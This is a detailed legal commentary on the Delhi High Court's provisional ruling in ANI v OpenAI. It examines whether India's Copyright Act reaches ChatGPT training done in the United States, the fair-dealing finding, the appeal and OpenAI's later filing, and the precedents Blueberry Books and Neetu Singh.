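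The output claim failed on the evidence. ANI's complaint contained nine examples, but its counsel addressed only one in oral argument, the interview with Neeraj Chopra's mother. ChatGPT first summarised the interview in its own words. When ANI asked it to say "exactly what she said", ChatGPT gave part of a quotation along with its own commentary. Justice Bansal thought the speaker, not ANI, probably owned the copyright in her words. He compared the articles and the answers as wholes and found no substantial similarity. ANI had cited *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), in which a Munich court found that ChatGPT had memorised song lyrics, but the judge noted that the prompts in that case were simple and the reproduction was word for word.

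The remaining considerations also favoured OpenAI. ANI's earlier offer of a licence suggested that money could compensate it if it won at trial. ANI and its subscribers could also have blocked crawlers from their websites. Justice Bansal feared that an injunction would harm ChatGPT's users in India and the companies developing language models there, and he refused to grant one.

OpenAI therefore won on its second argument after provisionally losing on its first. If the Indian Act does not cover the training, a court need not decide whether it was fair dealing under that Act.

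### Where the copying happened

The chain-of-events reasoning is hard to reconcile with what Justice Bansal wrote about storage. He identified one act in the training claim that section 14 reserves to the owner, reproduction by electronic storage, and he placed that storage in the United States. The steps he placed in India were access and transmission.

Section 14 does not give the owner of a literary work an exclusive right to access it. Anyone may open a web page and read it, subject to any contract or technical barrier. Transmission is closer to an act reserved to the owner, who controls communication of the work to the public. But OpenAI did not communicate an article to the public by fetching it for itself, and the computer that sent the page was acting for ANI or one of its subscribers. The chain Justice Bansal described is therefore connected with India but includes no infringing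 act there. SpicyIP found the implications of the "terminal step" passage unclear, and asked whether he meant only that foreign servers do not by themselves deprive Indian courts of jurisdiction.

ANI's best reply is that reproduction is an activity with a beginning and an end, and the Act does not specify that it takes place where it ends. If a clerk in Delhi faxes a page and a copy comes out in Virginia, it would be odd to say that nothing relevant to copying happened in Delhi. A download also moves text from one place to another, so a court that looks only at the receiving disk ignores part of the operation.

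The reply is a good one against a developer that directs the copying from India, as the clerk did when he chose to send the page from Delhi. But OpenAI denies having servers in India, and Justice Bansal did not find that its staff or crawlers worked there. Machines in India may have briefly held fragments of ANI's pages in transit, but he made no finding about that either. Such fragments would probably not help ANI much, because a separate exception in section 52(1)(b) protects transient storage that is purely part of the technical process of transmission.

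The reasoning fits a question about jurisdiction better than one about how far the Copyright Act reaches. Section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows a suit where the cause of action, meaning the facts a claimant must prove, arises "wholly or in part". One link in Delhi can satisfy that rule, which only determines which court hears a dispute. The Copyright Act has no corresponding rule that copying partly in India makes the whole process an Indian infringement. In Justice Bansal's summary, Ramanujan submitted that the foreign location of the training did not deprive the court of "jurisdiction". Justice Bansal then used much the same argument to decide the Act's reach.

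If other countries adopted the chain-of-events reasoning, two countries' laws could govern the same storage. Suppose a company in Bengaluru copies 40,000 articles from a newspaper's servers in Nairobi and stores them in India. Indian law plainly governs the storage. Under the same reasoning, Kenyan law would govern it too, because the chain began with access from Kenya. One law might permit the copying while the other forbade it. Such overlaps also occur in other fields, including competition law, but statutes there usually define the link to a country that is required for its law to apply. Justice Bansal didn't say how much of the chain must be in India, or whether access alone would be enough if the developer had no Indian users.

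The evasion argument has a similar weakness. It depends on the assumption that Indian law would have applied to the copying if the developer had not moved the servers. That would be true of an Indian company that rented machines in Virginia to avoid the Act. But OpenAI is an American company that trains its models in the United States, and Justice Bansal did not find that it had moved anything out of India. ANI could also still sue in the United States under American law, though perhaps at great expense.

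A stronger version of the argument is about competition between developers. An Indian company that trains a model in Bengaluru must comply with the Indian Act. If an American company can copy the same articles in Virginia and sell its product to the same customers in Delhi, Indian law burdens only the company that trained at home. This is a real problem for Indian policy, but the fair-dealing finding reduces it for now because Indian developers can rely on the same exception. But like the fear of evasion, it is mainly a reason for Parliament to write a rule.

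### Training and answers, joined and separated

In paragraph 54 Justice Bansal joined the two claims because "the output claim is based on training". His later findings about ANI's examples weaken that premise. He attributed the answers to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), not training, because the models had finished training before ANI published the articles. In paragraph 202 he also found "no factual foundation" in the complaint for a finding that the training infringed ANI's copyright. ANI had not identified any article that OpenAI used in training.

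The answers in Delhi therefore did not show that OpenAI had copied those articles abroad for training. The judge also provisionally found that the answers did not infringe. The forward-looking argument can thus connect the training to very little in India, only nine sets of answers about articles that were not in the training data.

The first of two replies is that a court usually decides whether its law could apply from what the claimant alleges, before deciding what the claimant has proved. ANI alleged that ChatGPT memorised its articles and repeated them in Delhi. If so, the claims are connected, and ANI may find better examples before trial, such as answers that repeat reports from 2021. This reply explains the order in which the judgment takes the issues, and it fits the court's caution in paragraph 55.

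The other reply is that training contributes to every answer, including those that use RAG. ChatGPT could not have summarised the Chopra interview if OpenAI had never trained it to write. That is true, but copyright infringement depends on particular acts of copying particular works, and this connection is very general. It links each answer to the whole collection of training text, of which ANI's work was a tiny part, and would connect every copyright owner in that collection with every country where people use ChatGPT.

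Guadamuz praised most of the judgment and found only the chain-of-events step dubious. He argued on TechnoLlama that there are good reasons to treat training and outputs as separate acts, and that merging them "does exactly what the extraterritoriality limit is meant to prevent". Srinivas and Vinu also thought that the judge had conflated training with output when he considered where the acts took place. Guadamuz described the result slightly differently from the judgment, as allowing the Act to apply to the output phase. The harder question was whether the Act covers training, and Justice Bansal preserved the training claim by joining it to the outputs.

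The fair-dealing analysis depends on treating training and answers separately, which makes joining them harder to defend. Justice Bansal described training as "completely an internal process" and reasoned that the use was private because OpenAI kept the articles in a closed space where no member of the public could read them. Ramanujan had warned against this step. He accepted that the process was private but argued that the use was not, because OpenAI trains its models to give answers to the public.

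The positions on the main issues were as follows.

| | Can the Delhi court hear the suit? | Does the Indian Act cover the training? | Is the training private use or research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No | Yes |
| ANI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adarsh Ramanujan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arul George Scaria | Yes | No | Yes |
| Justice Bansal (provisionally) | Yes | Not shown to fall outside it | Yes |

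OpenAI and Scaria consistently treated training as separate from the answers. Justice Bansal treated the two as inseparable when he considered where the training took place, but as separate when he considered whether it was private. His position can be defended because these are different questions. A company can copy an article in private and use what it learns to make a public product, just as a novelist researching a book can photocopy newspaper reports at home and show them to nobody.

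The defence supports the fair-dealing finding but weakens the argument that the Indian Act covers training abroad. If the novelist made the photocopies in New York and sold the book in Delhi, few lawyers would think the sale brought the photocopying under Indian law. Similarly, if the training is separate enough from the public answers to be private, it seems too separate for those answers to bring it within the Indian Act. ANI could use the same inconsistency to attack the fair-dealing finding, by arguing that training inseparable from public answers can't be private.

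### The disputed reliance on Blueberry Books

Justice Bansal also seems to have given two accounts of who relied on *Blueberry Books v Google India* (2016), a Division Bench decision involving Amazon. In paragraph 49 he wrote that OpenAI cited the case to support its argument that the Act does not apply abroad, and he answered that the Division Bench had not accepted Amazon's similar argument about infringement in the United States. But in paragraph 36.4 he recorded Sibal's submission that reliance on *Blueberry Books* was "misplaced". His summary of Scaria's submissions shows that it was Scaria who cited the case, to support the court's power to hear the suit.

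The two accounts may be compatible. A lawyer can deny that a case helps an opponent and still use a passage from it. Both sides filed written submissions that Justice Bansal only summarised, and OpenAI may have cited the Division Bench's description of Amazon's defence in its own. An error about who cited the precedent would not change what the precedent decided.

It could still have affected the reasoning. Scaria cited *Blueberry Books* and *Neetu Singh* on jurisdiction but concluded that the Act did not cover the training. Justice Bansal used both cases on the reach of the Act, without explaining why they supported a conclusion Scaria had not drawn from them.

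OpenAI had also argued that *Neetu Singh* was different because the infringement there took place within the Delhi court's territory, so the location of the servers was immaterial. Justice Bansal acknowledged in paragraph 53 that the material in *Neetu Singh* was circulating in Delhi, but he thought the case's reasoning was "fully applicable" to OpenAI. The comparison fits ChatGPT's answers, which people read in Delhi, but not the stored training data, which he found later in the judgment that OpenAI never made available to anyone.

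## OpenAI's November 2026 challenge

The July ruling included no injunction against OpenAI, but on 21 November OpenAI asked the Delhi High Court to overturn part of it, mainly because ANI had appealed the finding that the training was fair dealing. If the Division Bench agrees with ANI, OpenAI will need another defence to the training claim. The obvious one is that the Indian Copyright Act does not cover copying in the United States.

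### ANI's appeal

ANI had filed its appeal by 7 September. Jha's *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief* reported ANI's complaint that OpenAI has no right to copy and store news merely because the public can read it. The Division Bench of Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora issued notice on 15 September and set the next hearing for 5 December.

Most of the appeal concerns fair dealing. ANI argues that section 52 of the Act is a closed list of exceptions, unlike the open-ended American defence of fair use. According to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026), ANI says the exception for private use and research does not permit large-scale commercial exploitation.

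*Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* (Srivastava) reported ANI's further argument that OpenAI pays publishers, including the *Financial Times*, to license news it uses in training. ANI asks why OpenAI would buy licences for something the law already allows. OpenAI could answer that a licence may also cover access to a paywalled archive, a reliable feed or permission to show long extracts. Justice Bansal found no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue, but a lost licence fee is a different kind of harm, so ANI's argument could still affect whether the dealing was fair.

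Another ground concerns the harm an injunction would do. OpenAI pleaded that ANI's articles are a minuscule fraction of its training data, and ANI says this is hard to reconcile with the judge's fear that an injunction would damage AI development. OpenAI's best reply is that if ANI could get an injunction, other publishers could too. The Broadband India Forum, a think tank that intervened on OpenAI's side, told the Delhi High Court that an injunction would have "cascading effects" on other developers.

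ANI could win on fair dealing and still get no injunction, because Justice Bansal also found that money could compensate ANI and that an injunction would hurt ChatGPT's users. In *Wander v Antox* (1990), the Supreme Court of India held that an appeal court should not interfere with a judge's discretionary decision on an interim injunction unless the judge acted arbitrarily or ignored settled principles. The Division Bench could therefore dismiss ANI's appeal without deciding whether the Act covers training abroad.

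### Why the winner filed

The territorial defence would protect OpenAI more broadly than fair dealing does. Justice Bansal described fairness as a question of fact, degree and overall impression, so OpenAI may have to prove it again in each new suit. Another publisher might have a paywall, or records showing that readers left for ChatGPT. The Digital News Publishers Association, which supported ANI in court, includes The Times Group, Hindustan Times, India Today Group and The Hindu. A ruling that the Act does not cover training abroad would defeat all these publishers' training claims under it, whatever their evidence of harm.

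Such a ruling would also narrow ANI's suit to ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI could resist requests for evidence about what it collected and where. ANI would have no basis under Indian copyright law for demanding that OpenAI delete training data in the United States. OpenAI told Justice Bansal that deleting the data would conflict with its duty under American law to preserve it.

The July finding is provisional, so OpenAI could have waited and argued the point again at trial. But until a higher court overturns it, other publishers can cite the finding when they sue or negotiate. Reuters reported that the finding could expose AI companies around the world to lawsuits from Indian publishers.

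### Appeal or cross-objection

Reuters called the November document a "filing" and the proceedings an "appeal", which leaves the document's legal form unclear. Under Indian procedure, it is probably a cross-objection, in which the respondent to an appeal challenges part of the decision.

An appeal by OpenAI itself would face two difficulties. First, under section 13 of the Commercial Courts Act 2015, a party has 60 days to appeal against an order of this kind. That period ended on 22 September, and OpenAI filed 120 days after the judgment. Second, a party can normally appeal only against an order, not the reasons for it, and this order dismissed ANI's application, as OpenAI wanted.

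Order XLI, rule 22 of the Code of Civil Procedure covers this situation. A respondent may defend the result by arguing that the judge should have decided an issue in its favour. Since a 1976 amendment, a respondent may also file a cross-objection to an adverse finding even when it won overall. Order XLIII, rule 2 applies these rules, as far as possible, to appeals against interim orders. The respondent must file a cross-objection within one month of receiving notice of the appeal hearing, but the court may allow longer. OpenAI filed 67 days after the Division Bench issued notice, so it may have needed extra time, depending on when it received the notice.

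OpenAI could have used the territorial argument as a defence without filing anything. But the Supreme Court explained in *Banarsi v Ram Phal* (2003) that a respondent's cross-objection survives even if the other side withdraws its appeal. If the November filing is a cross-objection, ANI cannot remove the territorial question from the Division Bench by withdrawing its appeal.

The hearing was due on 5 December 2026. No news report on it had appeared by 6 December, so it is unclear whether the judges heard argument, adjourned the case or made an order.

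### OpenAI's argument and ANI's answer

OpenAI's argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Copyright Act covers only acts done in India.
2. OpenAI stored the training text and trained its models outside India.
3. Accessing a work is not an act that the Act reserves to the copyright owner.
4. The training claim therefore concerns no infringement in India, and it fails.

OpenAI had already argued the first two premises earlier in the suit, according to Bar and Bench's *ChatGPT data not stored in India, Copyright Act does not apply*. The third premise is a response to the chain-of-events reasoning.

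ANI told Reuters that Indian law applies because the training starts with taking content from its website in India. If "taking" means fetching a page, ANI still has to explain why access infringes. If it means copying the page, which the Act reserves to the owner, ANI must show that the copying happened in India. Even if the original article is in India, the crawler may have created the copy elsewhere, such as in Virginia.

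OpenAI also overstates what ANI has conceded. According to Reuters, OpenAI's filing states that the training claim "admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India". ANI accepts that the training took place in the United States, but not that every relevant act took place there.

OpenAI's argument also has a gap. Even if accessing a page does not infringe copyright, another act in India might do so while a crawler is fetching the page. OpenAI's conclusion follows only if it did nothing else in India that the Act reserves to the copyright owner.

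### Does fetching a page infringe anything in India?

Section 14 does not list access among the owner's rights, and a crawler that collects a report does not communicate it to the public. Requesting a web page also falls outside the other rights, such as issuing copies, public performance, translation and adaptation. OpenAI's third premise is therefore correct, though limited in scope.

Section 14 also gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to "authorise" the listed acts, but authorising copying infringes that right only if the Act covers the copying. In *Abkco v Music Collection International* (1995), the English Court of Appeal held that a Danish company acting from abroad could infringe British copyright by authorising copying, because the copying took place in Britain. By the same logic, an OpenAI manager in Delhi who ordered copying in Virginia would not have authorised anything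 that Indian copyright covers, unless the Act covers foreign copying.

ANI's better argument is that a copy is made in India when its website sends the page. A web server in Mumbai, for example, would respond to the crawler's request by reading the article from disk into working memory, usually encrypting it, and dividing it into packets of up to about 1,500 bytes. It would keep each packet until the receiving computer confirmed receipt, which takes roughly a fifth of a second if that computer is in Virginia. The server would therefore briefly hold an extra copy of the article.

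Justice Bansal counted temporary storage as reproduction and set no minimum time, so the copy in Mumbai could be a reproduction in India, which the chain-of-events reasoning lacked. ANI would still have to show that OpenAI made the copy, that ANI had not consented to it and that no exception applied.

It is not obvious who makes such a copy. A library visitor who puts a page into a photocopier and presses the button makes the copy, although the library owns the machine. If the visitor instead telephones and asks a librarian to post a copy, the librarian makes it. A crawler's request resembles pressing the button because it triggers an automatic process. But it seems more like the telephone call, because ANI or its hosting company controls the server, decides in advance what it will send and can program it to refuse crawlers. On that view, ANI copied its own article, or its host did so with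 permission, and neither infringed copyright.

Consent is another problem for ANI. Anyone who publishes an open web page must accept the copies needed to deliver it, or every reader would be an infringer. ANI can argue that this permission covers readers, not companies that keep articles for commercial use. Justice Bansal found that ANI could have blocked crawlers but had not, though he used that fact to decide whether to grant an injunction, not to find that ANI had agreed to training. Section 30 of the Act provides for licences in writing, which makes it harder to infer a broad permission from silence. ANI's offer of a paid licence in October 2024 is good evidence that it did not regard training as free after that date.

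ANI's distinction between delivering pages and keeping them is sensible, but it does not help ANI show infringement in India. If ANI consented to the delivery of its pages and objected only to what OpenAI did with them afterwards, only the storage lacked consent, and that took place in the United States. To show an unlawful copy in India, ANI has to argue that it refused consent to the delivery as well. Website terms that barred automated collection might support that argument, and so might a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

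### The exceptions for temporary copies

Even an unauthorised copy in the Mumbai server's memory would probably fall within section 52(1)(b), the exception for transient or incidental storage during transmission, because the server holds it only to send the page. The exception does not depend on why the recipient wants the page or whether the owner has objected.

The exception for transient or incidental copies is much less useful for the copies in the United States. Ramanujan submitted that the copies OpenAI made during training were not transient or incidental in the required sense, and the Indian Music Industry, a trade body for record companies, agreed. They have a strong case, because a developer that saves an article, filters it and feeds it into training is using the copy rather than passing it on. Justice Bansal did not decide the point because he relied on fair dealing.

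Section 52(1)(c) covers transient or incidental storage for "providing electronic links, access or integration". Unlike section 52(1)(b), it does not apply if the owner has expressly prohibited the link or access, or if the person responsible knows or has good reason to believe that the stored copy is infringing. If the owner complains in writing, the person responsible for the storage must stop facilitating access for 21 days or until a court order, whichever comes first. Access may resume if no order is received within the 21 days.

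This exception suits search engines and other services that direct people to websites. It might matter for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) if OpenAI fetched ANI's pages onto a server in India to answer users' questions and link to the source. In that case, a robots.txt file could matter as an express prohibition. The exception fits training poorly, because a training copy does not give anyone a link or access to the article.

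On the facts known so far, section 14 does not defeat OpenAI's argument. Fetching a page may create a brief copy in India, but ANI probably made that copy or consented to it, and section 52(1)(b) probably covers it anyway. Even if ANI won on all these points, it would have proved infringement only by a copy that lasted a fraction of a second. It would still need a separate reason to apply Indian law to the lasting copy in Virginia.

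### If the facts were different

A crawler in India would change the analysis. Suppose a contractor working for OpenAI rented a machine in Mumbai, saved each day's ANI reports to its disk and sent them to Virginia overnight. The contractor would have reproduced the reports in India. Section 52(1)(b) would probably not apply, because the machine stored the reports to build a collection, so the defence would have to be fair dealing. If the machine relayed packets without saving the reports, it would be more like a router. OpenAI says it maintains no servers in India, but that does not obviously rule out a contractor's machine, and ANI could seek evidence about this at trial. Even then, the infringement would be the copying in Mumbai, and a court would need another argument to bring the later training within the Act.

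The place where a developer stores its dataset matters even more. An American company and an Indian company could both download the same ANI reports from Common Crawl's archive of web pages, the first to Virginia and the second to Hyderabad, without visiting ANI's website. The Indian company would be reproducing the reports in India, so the Act would plainly apply. The American company would be copying from an archive compiled perhaps years earlier. To apply the Act to it, a court would have to trace the chain of events back through Common Crawl's crawler.

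ANI's answer to OpenAI would be weaker if its pages came from servers outside India, such as those of a content delivery network or a subscriber in London. Conversely, if a French newspaper's delivery network used a server in Mumbai, a Brazilian developer that copied the newspaper could be subject to Indian law because of a routing decision it knew nothing about.

A court could avoid these accidents by basing the test on where a work was published instead of where the server was. Conventus Law came close to this test when it described the July ruling as covering foreign companies that access and copy "Indian-published" content. But the test would apply Indian copyright law to Indian works wherever they were copied, which is hard to reconcile with national treatment under the Berne Convention. India could not easily let an Indian publisher sue over copying in Virginia while refusing the same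 right to a Kenyan publisher, and if it allowed both, the Act would cover copying almost anywhere.

Bypassing a paywall would mainly affect the arguments about consent and fairness. ANI did not allege that OpenAI had done this, and Justice Bansal relied partly on the articles being free to read. A publisher whose paywall a crawler had bypassed could say that it never agreed to send the page. It might also use section 65A of the Copyright Act, which makes it a crime to get around technical protection with the intention of infringing copyright. But the territorial problem would arise again, because there may be no intention to infringe Indian copyright if the planned copying is abroad.

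The Information Technology Act 2000 might give such a publisher a better claim. Under section 43, a person who accesses a computer or copies data from it without permission from whoever is in charge of it may have to pay compensation. Unlike the Copyright Act, this law regulates access, and it expressly covers conduct abroad that involves a computer in India. But the publisher would have to prove unauthorised access to a computer rather than copyright infringement, which would be hard if its pages were open to everyone.

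### What each outcome would change

The effect of the Division Bench's decision depends on both territory and fair dealing. The table assumes that the developer copies freely available news for training and that a foreign developer does all its copying and storage abroad. It covers only liability for training under Indian copyright law, not liability for a chatbot's answers.

| If the court decides that | Indian publishers | Foreign developers | Developers training in India |
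|---|---|---|---|
| the Act covers training abroad and the training is fair dealing | Can sue, but must show that their facts differ from ANI's | Must defend the fairness of their training in India | Must do the same |
| the Act covers training abroad and the training is not fair dealing | Can seek damages or licence fees from both groups | Need licences, or must leave Indian news out | Need licences |
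| the Act does not cover training abroad and the training is fair dealing | Have no claim against foreign developers and a weak one against Indian developers | Need no Indian defence | Depend on fair dealing |
| the Act does not cover training abroad and the training is not fair dealing | Can claim only against those who copied in India | Need no Indian licence | Need licences that foreign rivals do not |

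The first row shows the position after July. The outcome in the third row would change little immediately, since publishers have already provisionally lost on fair dealing. It would matter later if the Supreme Court narrowed the exception or Parliament amended it. Foreign developers would be unaffected unless Parliament also extended the Act to training abroad.

The second row shows the best outcome for ANI, but it would not be enough to win the suit. ANI would still have to prove which articles OpenAI had used, and a court order against a company that keeps its data abroad can be hard to enforce. The ruling would still improve ANI's bargaining position, because OpenAI has many paying users in India and would not want to ignore an Indian judgment. Smaller foreign developers with no Indian business might risk ignoring one.

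The outcome in the fourth row would be the worst for Indian developers. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that launched a language model in February 2026, would need licences for news that an American competitor could copy without one under Indian law. Justice Bansal thought it would be "economically unviable" to develop a model with licences from many sources. An Indian company could respond with the kind of evasion he feared, by storing its data and training in Singapore. A 2021 statute there permits copying for computational data analysis, including commercial analysis, if the user has lawful access to the material.

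Reuters reported that a win for OpenAI could leave Indian publishers unable to sue in Indian courts over training done abroad. They could still sue in India over answers that reproduced their articles. They could also sue over the training in the country where it took place, but a small regional newspaper is much less likely than ANI to be able to afford litigation in California.

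## Blueberry Books and Neetu Singh: the two precedents the court relied on

Justice Bansal cited two Delhi High Court decisions for his finding on training abroad, *Blueberry Books v Google India* (2016) and *Neetu Singh v Telegram* (2022), and the Division Bench will have to consider them if it reviews that finding. In both cases a technology company argued that the important events or machines were outside India, and lost. But the question in *Blueberry Books* was whether Amazon should remain a defendant, and in *Neetu Singh* it was whether Telegram had to identify some of its users. Both decisions start from the rules on where in India a claimant may sue.

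### Choosing a court in India

Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act lets copyright owners sue where they do business, in addition to the places allowed by the general rule in section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure. A parliamentary committee proposed it in 1956 because many authors were not suing infringers when the court was far from home. The committee seems to have been thinking of distances within India, as when an author in Madras would have to sue a printer in Calcutta.

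In *Exphar SA & Anr vs Eupharma Laboratories Ltd. & Anr*, Justice Pal (2004), writing for the Supreme Court, explained section 62(2). Exphar sold malaria tablets under the name Maloxine and claimed copyright in the carton design. It accused a former manufacturer of continuing to make the tablets and exporting them, including to a company in Nigeria. The Delhi High Court had declined to hear the suit, partly because the goods were sold only outside India. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that section 62(2) lets claimants sue in courts beyond those available under the Code, and that a judge deciding an objection to jurisdiction before trial must assume the claimant's allegations are true.

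*Exphar* may not help ANI much. The Supreme Court revived an Indian copyright claim although the sales were abroad, but it sent the case back without deciding whether selling a carton in Nigeria could infringe Indian copyright. The case also had links to India, since Exphar alleged that the manufacturer was planning to sell the tablets in India, and the manufacturer had presumably packed its exports there.

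The Supreme Court limited section 62(2) in *Indian Performing Rights Society Ltd. vs. Sanjay Dalia & Anr* (2015). The society, a music licensing body with its head office in Mumbai, sued a Mumbai cinema owner in Delhi, where it had a branch. Justice Mishra held that owners cannot sue at a distant branch when the infringement happened where they have their head office. Justice Patel gave an example in *Manugraph India Limited v Simarq Technologies Pvt. Ltd* (2016). A company with its registered office in Mumbai and a branch in Port Blair can sue in Mumbai or Delhi, but not in Port Blair, if both the defendant and the infringement are in Delhi. This limit does not affect ANI, whose registered office is in Delhi.

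Websites raised a further problem because people can open them anywhere. In *Banyan Tree Holding (P) Limited vs A. Murali Krishna Reddy & Anr* (2009), a hotel group from Singapore sued two defendants from Hyderabad for passing off, which means presenting one's goods or services as somebody else's. The defendants were advertising a property project as "Banyan Tree Retreat". Neither side did business in Delhi, so the Delhi court had jurisdiction only if part of the cause of action arose there. Justice Muralidhar, writing for a Division Bench, held that the claimant had to show that the defendants had aimed their website at customers in Delhi, had made a commercial transaction with at least one of them and had thereby harmed the claimant there. Showing that people in Delhi could open the site was not enough, even if the site was interactive.

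The judges also held that a single "trap" transaction arranged by the claimant would not satisfy this test. That supports SpicyIP's objection to basing jurisdiction on ChatGPT's answers to ANI's own prompts. But the *Banyan Tree* test is for claimants who do not do business in the area, and the judges expressly distinguished them from owners who can use section 62(2), as ANI can.

These decisions concern which court can hear a case, and they don't settle which country's copyright law applies. *Exphar* and *Sanjay Dalia* deal with the claimant's choice of court, and *Banyan Tree* deals with the defendant's connection to the place where the court sits. *Navigating Global Jurisdiction*, a commentary on the website Conflict of Laws, also discusses *Banyan Tree* as a way to establish jurisdiction. A copyright owner could satisfy all these rules and still lose because the Indian Act does not cover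 what the defendant did.

### Blueberry Books and the downloads in America

Blueberry Books, a publisher in Delhi, released a children's book series called *Moral Stories* in 2003. In February 2012 it found several of the stories, including "The Greedy Fisherman" and "The Lazy Penguin", in an app called Story Time for Kids. Blueberry alleged that the app copied its text and drawings, added a voice-over, and offered the stories in French, Italian and Chinese as well as English. It sued the app's developer and companies connected with the stores that distributed the app, including Google, Amazon and Research in Motion, which made BlackBerry phones.

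The developer accepted a temporary injunction in April 2012. The Indian subsidiaries of Google and Research in Motion asked the court to drop them from the suit, saying that their foreign parents ran the stores. Amazon also asked to be dropped, saying that its app store served only customers in the United States and used filters to keep others out, and that it knew of only 33 downloads, worth about 25 US dollars in total. It argued that the Act covers only infringement in India, so section 62(2) could not give a Delhi court power over these American downloads.

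Justice Muralidhar, who had written *Banyan Tree*, removed all three companies from the suit in *Blueberry Books and Others Vs Google India Pvt. Ltd. and Others* (2013). On Blueberry's appeal, Justices Ravindra Bhat and Deepa Sharma put them back.

In *Blueberry Books & Ors. vs Google India Pvt. Ltd & Ors* (2016), Justice Bhat began his discussion of Amazon's objection with a point that favours OpenAI: "That the Copyright Act applies territorially is undeniable." But he decided that this alone did not prevent the court from hearing the case. Blueberry did business in Delhi, and Amazon did not deny that it provided services there. Neither section 62(2) nor section 20 required the alleged infringement to have happened in Delhi as well. The court had jurisdiction even if Amazon was right that no infringement had occurred in India, and Amazon could raise its other defences later.

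Justice Bansal quoted a later paragraph, numbered 27 in his judgment and 20 in some copies, in which the Division Bench addressed Amazon's argument that the Act did not apply to infringement in the United States. The judges observed that this argument depended on Amazon's own account of its download restrictions and sales. They called these matters "contentious" and said that accepting them would mean "giving disproportionate weight to the pleadings of one party" and would finally defeat the publisher's rights.

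In this passage, the court leaves the facts for trial. Blueberry had alleged that customers in Delhi could buy the stories from all the defendants. If Amazon had sold the app to a family in Delhi, the sale would have taken place in India, and the court could have applied the Act without extending it to the United States. Amazon's territorial defence depended on its own account of the facts, which the judges refused to assume was true.

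In the same passage, the court also called the download restrictions and the number of American downloads "not relevant". The more natural meaning is that these facts could not decide Amazon's application to leave the suit, because the court explained in the same sentence that Amazon's account was disputed and could not yet be accepted. ANI could argue that if the place of download made no difference, perhaps the Act covered downloads everywhere. That wider reading would contradict what Justice Bhat had written about territoriality three paragraphs earlier.

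Both sides in ANI's case agree that the training took place in the United States, so a judge can consider whether the Act covers it without resolving a factual dispute about where it happened. *Blueberry Books* would have supported Justice Bansal if he had merely postponed the question until there was evidence of where OpenAI's crawlers and ANI's web servers were.

The two cases also differed in what the plaintiff had to show. Amazon wanted to leave the suit before trial, so the judges had to give Blueberry the benefit of the doubt. ANI wanted an injunction, so it needed a prima facie case, including a reason why Indian law governed the training. Justice Bansal concluded cautiously that OpenAI had not yet shown the Act to be inapplicable. That would have been a good answer to a company in Amazon's position, but it does not fully support an injunction because it leaves open whether ANI had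 met its own burden. This could matter if the Division Bench accepts ANI's argument on fair dealing and has to decide whether ANI has a prima facie case.

*Blueberry Books* carries more weight in the appeal than *Neetu Singh* because it was decided by a Division Bench rather than a single judge. A Division Bench normally follows another Division Bench's decision or, if it disagrees, refers the question to a larger bench. OpenAI can therefore cite Justice Bhat's sentence on territoriality, although he was stating a premise that neither side seems to have contested. ANI can cite the decision to show that the Delhi court may hear its case, but that does not answer OpenAI's objection about which law applies.

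### Neetu Singh and the Telegram channels

Neetu Singh writes books and gives lectures for people taking India's competitive examinations, such as those for government and banking jobs. Her company, KD Campus, runs coaching centres. She found people sharing her lecture videos and PDF copies of her books on channels of the messaging app Telegram, and some charged a fee. Telegram blocked many of the channels she reported, but new ones replaced them. For example, the day after it blocked one on 18 September 2020, a channel appeared at the same address with a 1 added to the end.

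Blocking was therefore not enough, and Singh could not claim damages from the people behind the channels because she did not know who they were. She asked the Delhi High Court to order Telegram to identify them. Telegram's lawyer, Amit Sibal, who later represented OpenAI against ANI, argued that the data was on servers in Singapore and that under Singapore's data protection law only a Singapore court could order its release. Telegram also cited its users' privacy and Indian rules that protect intermediaries, which are companies that carry other people's messages.

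Justice Prathiba M. Singh, who as an advocate had argued Blueberry's appeal, rejected these defences on 30 August 2022. In *Neetu Singh & Anr. v. Telegram FZ LLC & Ors* (2022), she ordered Telegram to give the court, in a sealed cover, the phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses that people had used to upload the material. She said the order was not a comment on Telegram's own liability, so she did not decide whether Telegram had infringed Indian copyright by storing the videos in Singapore.

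Justice Bansal relied on paragraph 46, which contains the judgment's broadest language. Justice Singh wrote there that, in an age of cloud computing, "conventional concepts of territoriality cannot be strictly applied". She was explaining why a company could not deprive Indian courts of their power, or copyright owners of their remedies there, by keeping its servers abroad. An earlier paragraph makes the same point about cloud storage and also refers to the powers of Indian courts. Read with the order she made, paragraph 46 means that a court in Delhi can make Telegram produce information it keeps in Singapore, but it does not follow that India's Copyright Act covers copying there.

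She did not need to apply the Act there, because she thought that infringement was happening in India. The works were circulating in Delhi. The channels offered material for Indian examinations, so she thought their operators were probably in India and had uploaded the files from there. Telegram had not claimed that the operators' devices were abroad. The law firm AZB & Partners gave the same explanation of the decision in *Foreign Intermediaries Having Servers Outside India Could Be Directed to Disclose Identities* (2022), citing Telegram's wide availability in India and the infringement there.

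Justice Singh's discussion of Singapore's law also fits the territorial principle. She noted that Singapore belongs to the Berne Convention, so the lectures also had copyright protection there, and she thought that sharing them without permission would break Singapore's law too. If the Indian Act had covered copying in Singapore, she could have relied on it instead of the protection that Singapore gives foreign authors.

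### A messaging service and a closed training system

Suppose a channel operator in Delhi uploads one of Neetu Singh's lectures from a phone, and 300 students in India download it. The operator communicates the lecture to the public from India, and the students make copies there. Telegram's server in Singapore connects the operator with the students. If Telegram moved the server to Mumbai, the operator and the students would still do the same things in the same places.

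Training on ANI's articles involves no comparable distribution in India. If OpenAI moved its training server to Mumbai, the main act of copying would happen in India. The server's location is therefore central to the training claim, though it was incidental to the infringement in *Neetu Singh*.

A closer comparison would be a rival coaching company in Singapore that downloads Neetu Singh's lectures from her website and keeps them on a locked server. Its teachers in Singapore study the videos, write a new course in their own words and sell it online to students in India. Singh might have a claim under Singapore's copyright law over the saved videos, and an Indian claim if the new course copied her wording. But her case against Telegram does not establish that saving the videos in Singapore would infringe Indian copyright. In that case, she knew that people in India were receiving her own lectures,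 whereas the rival's students would receive a different course.

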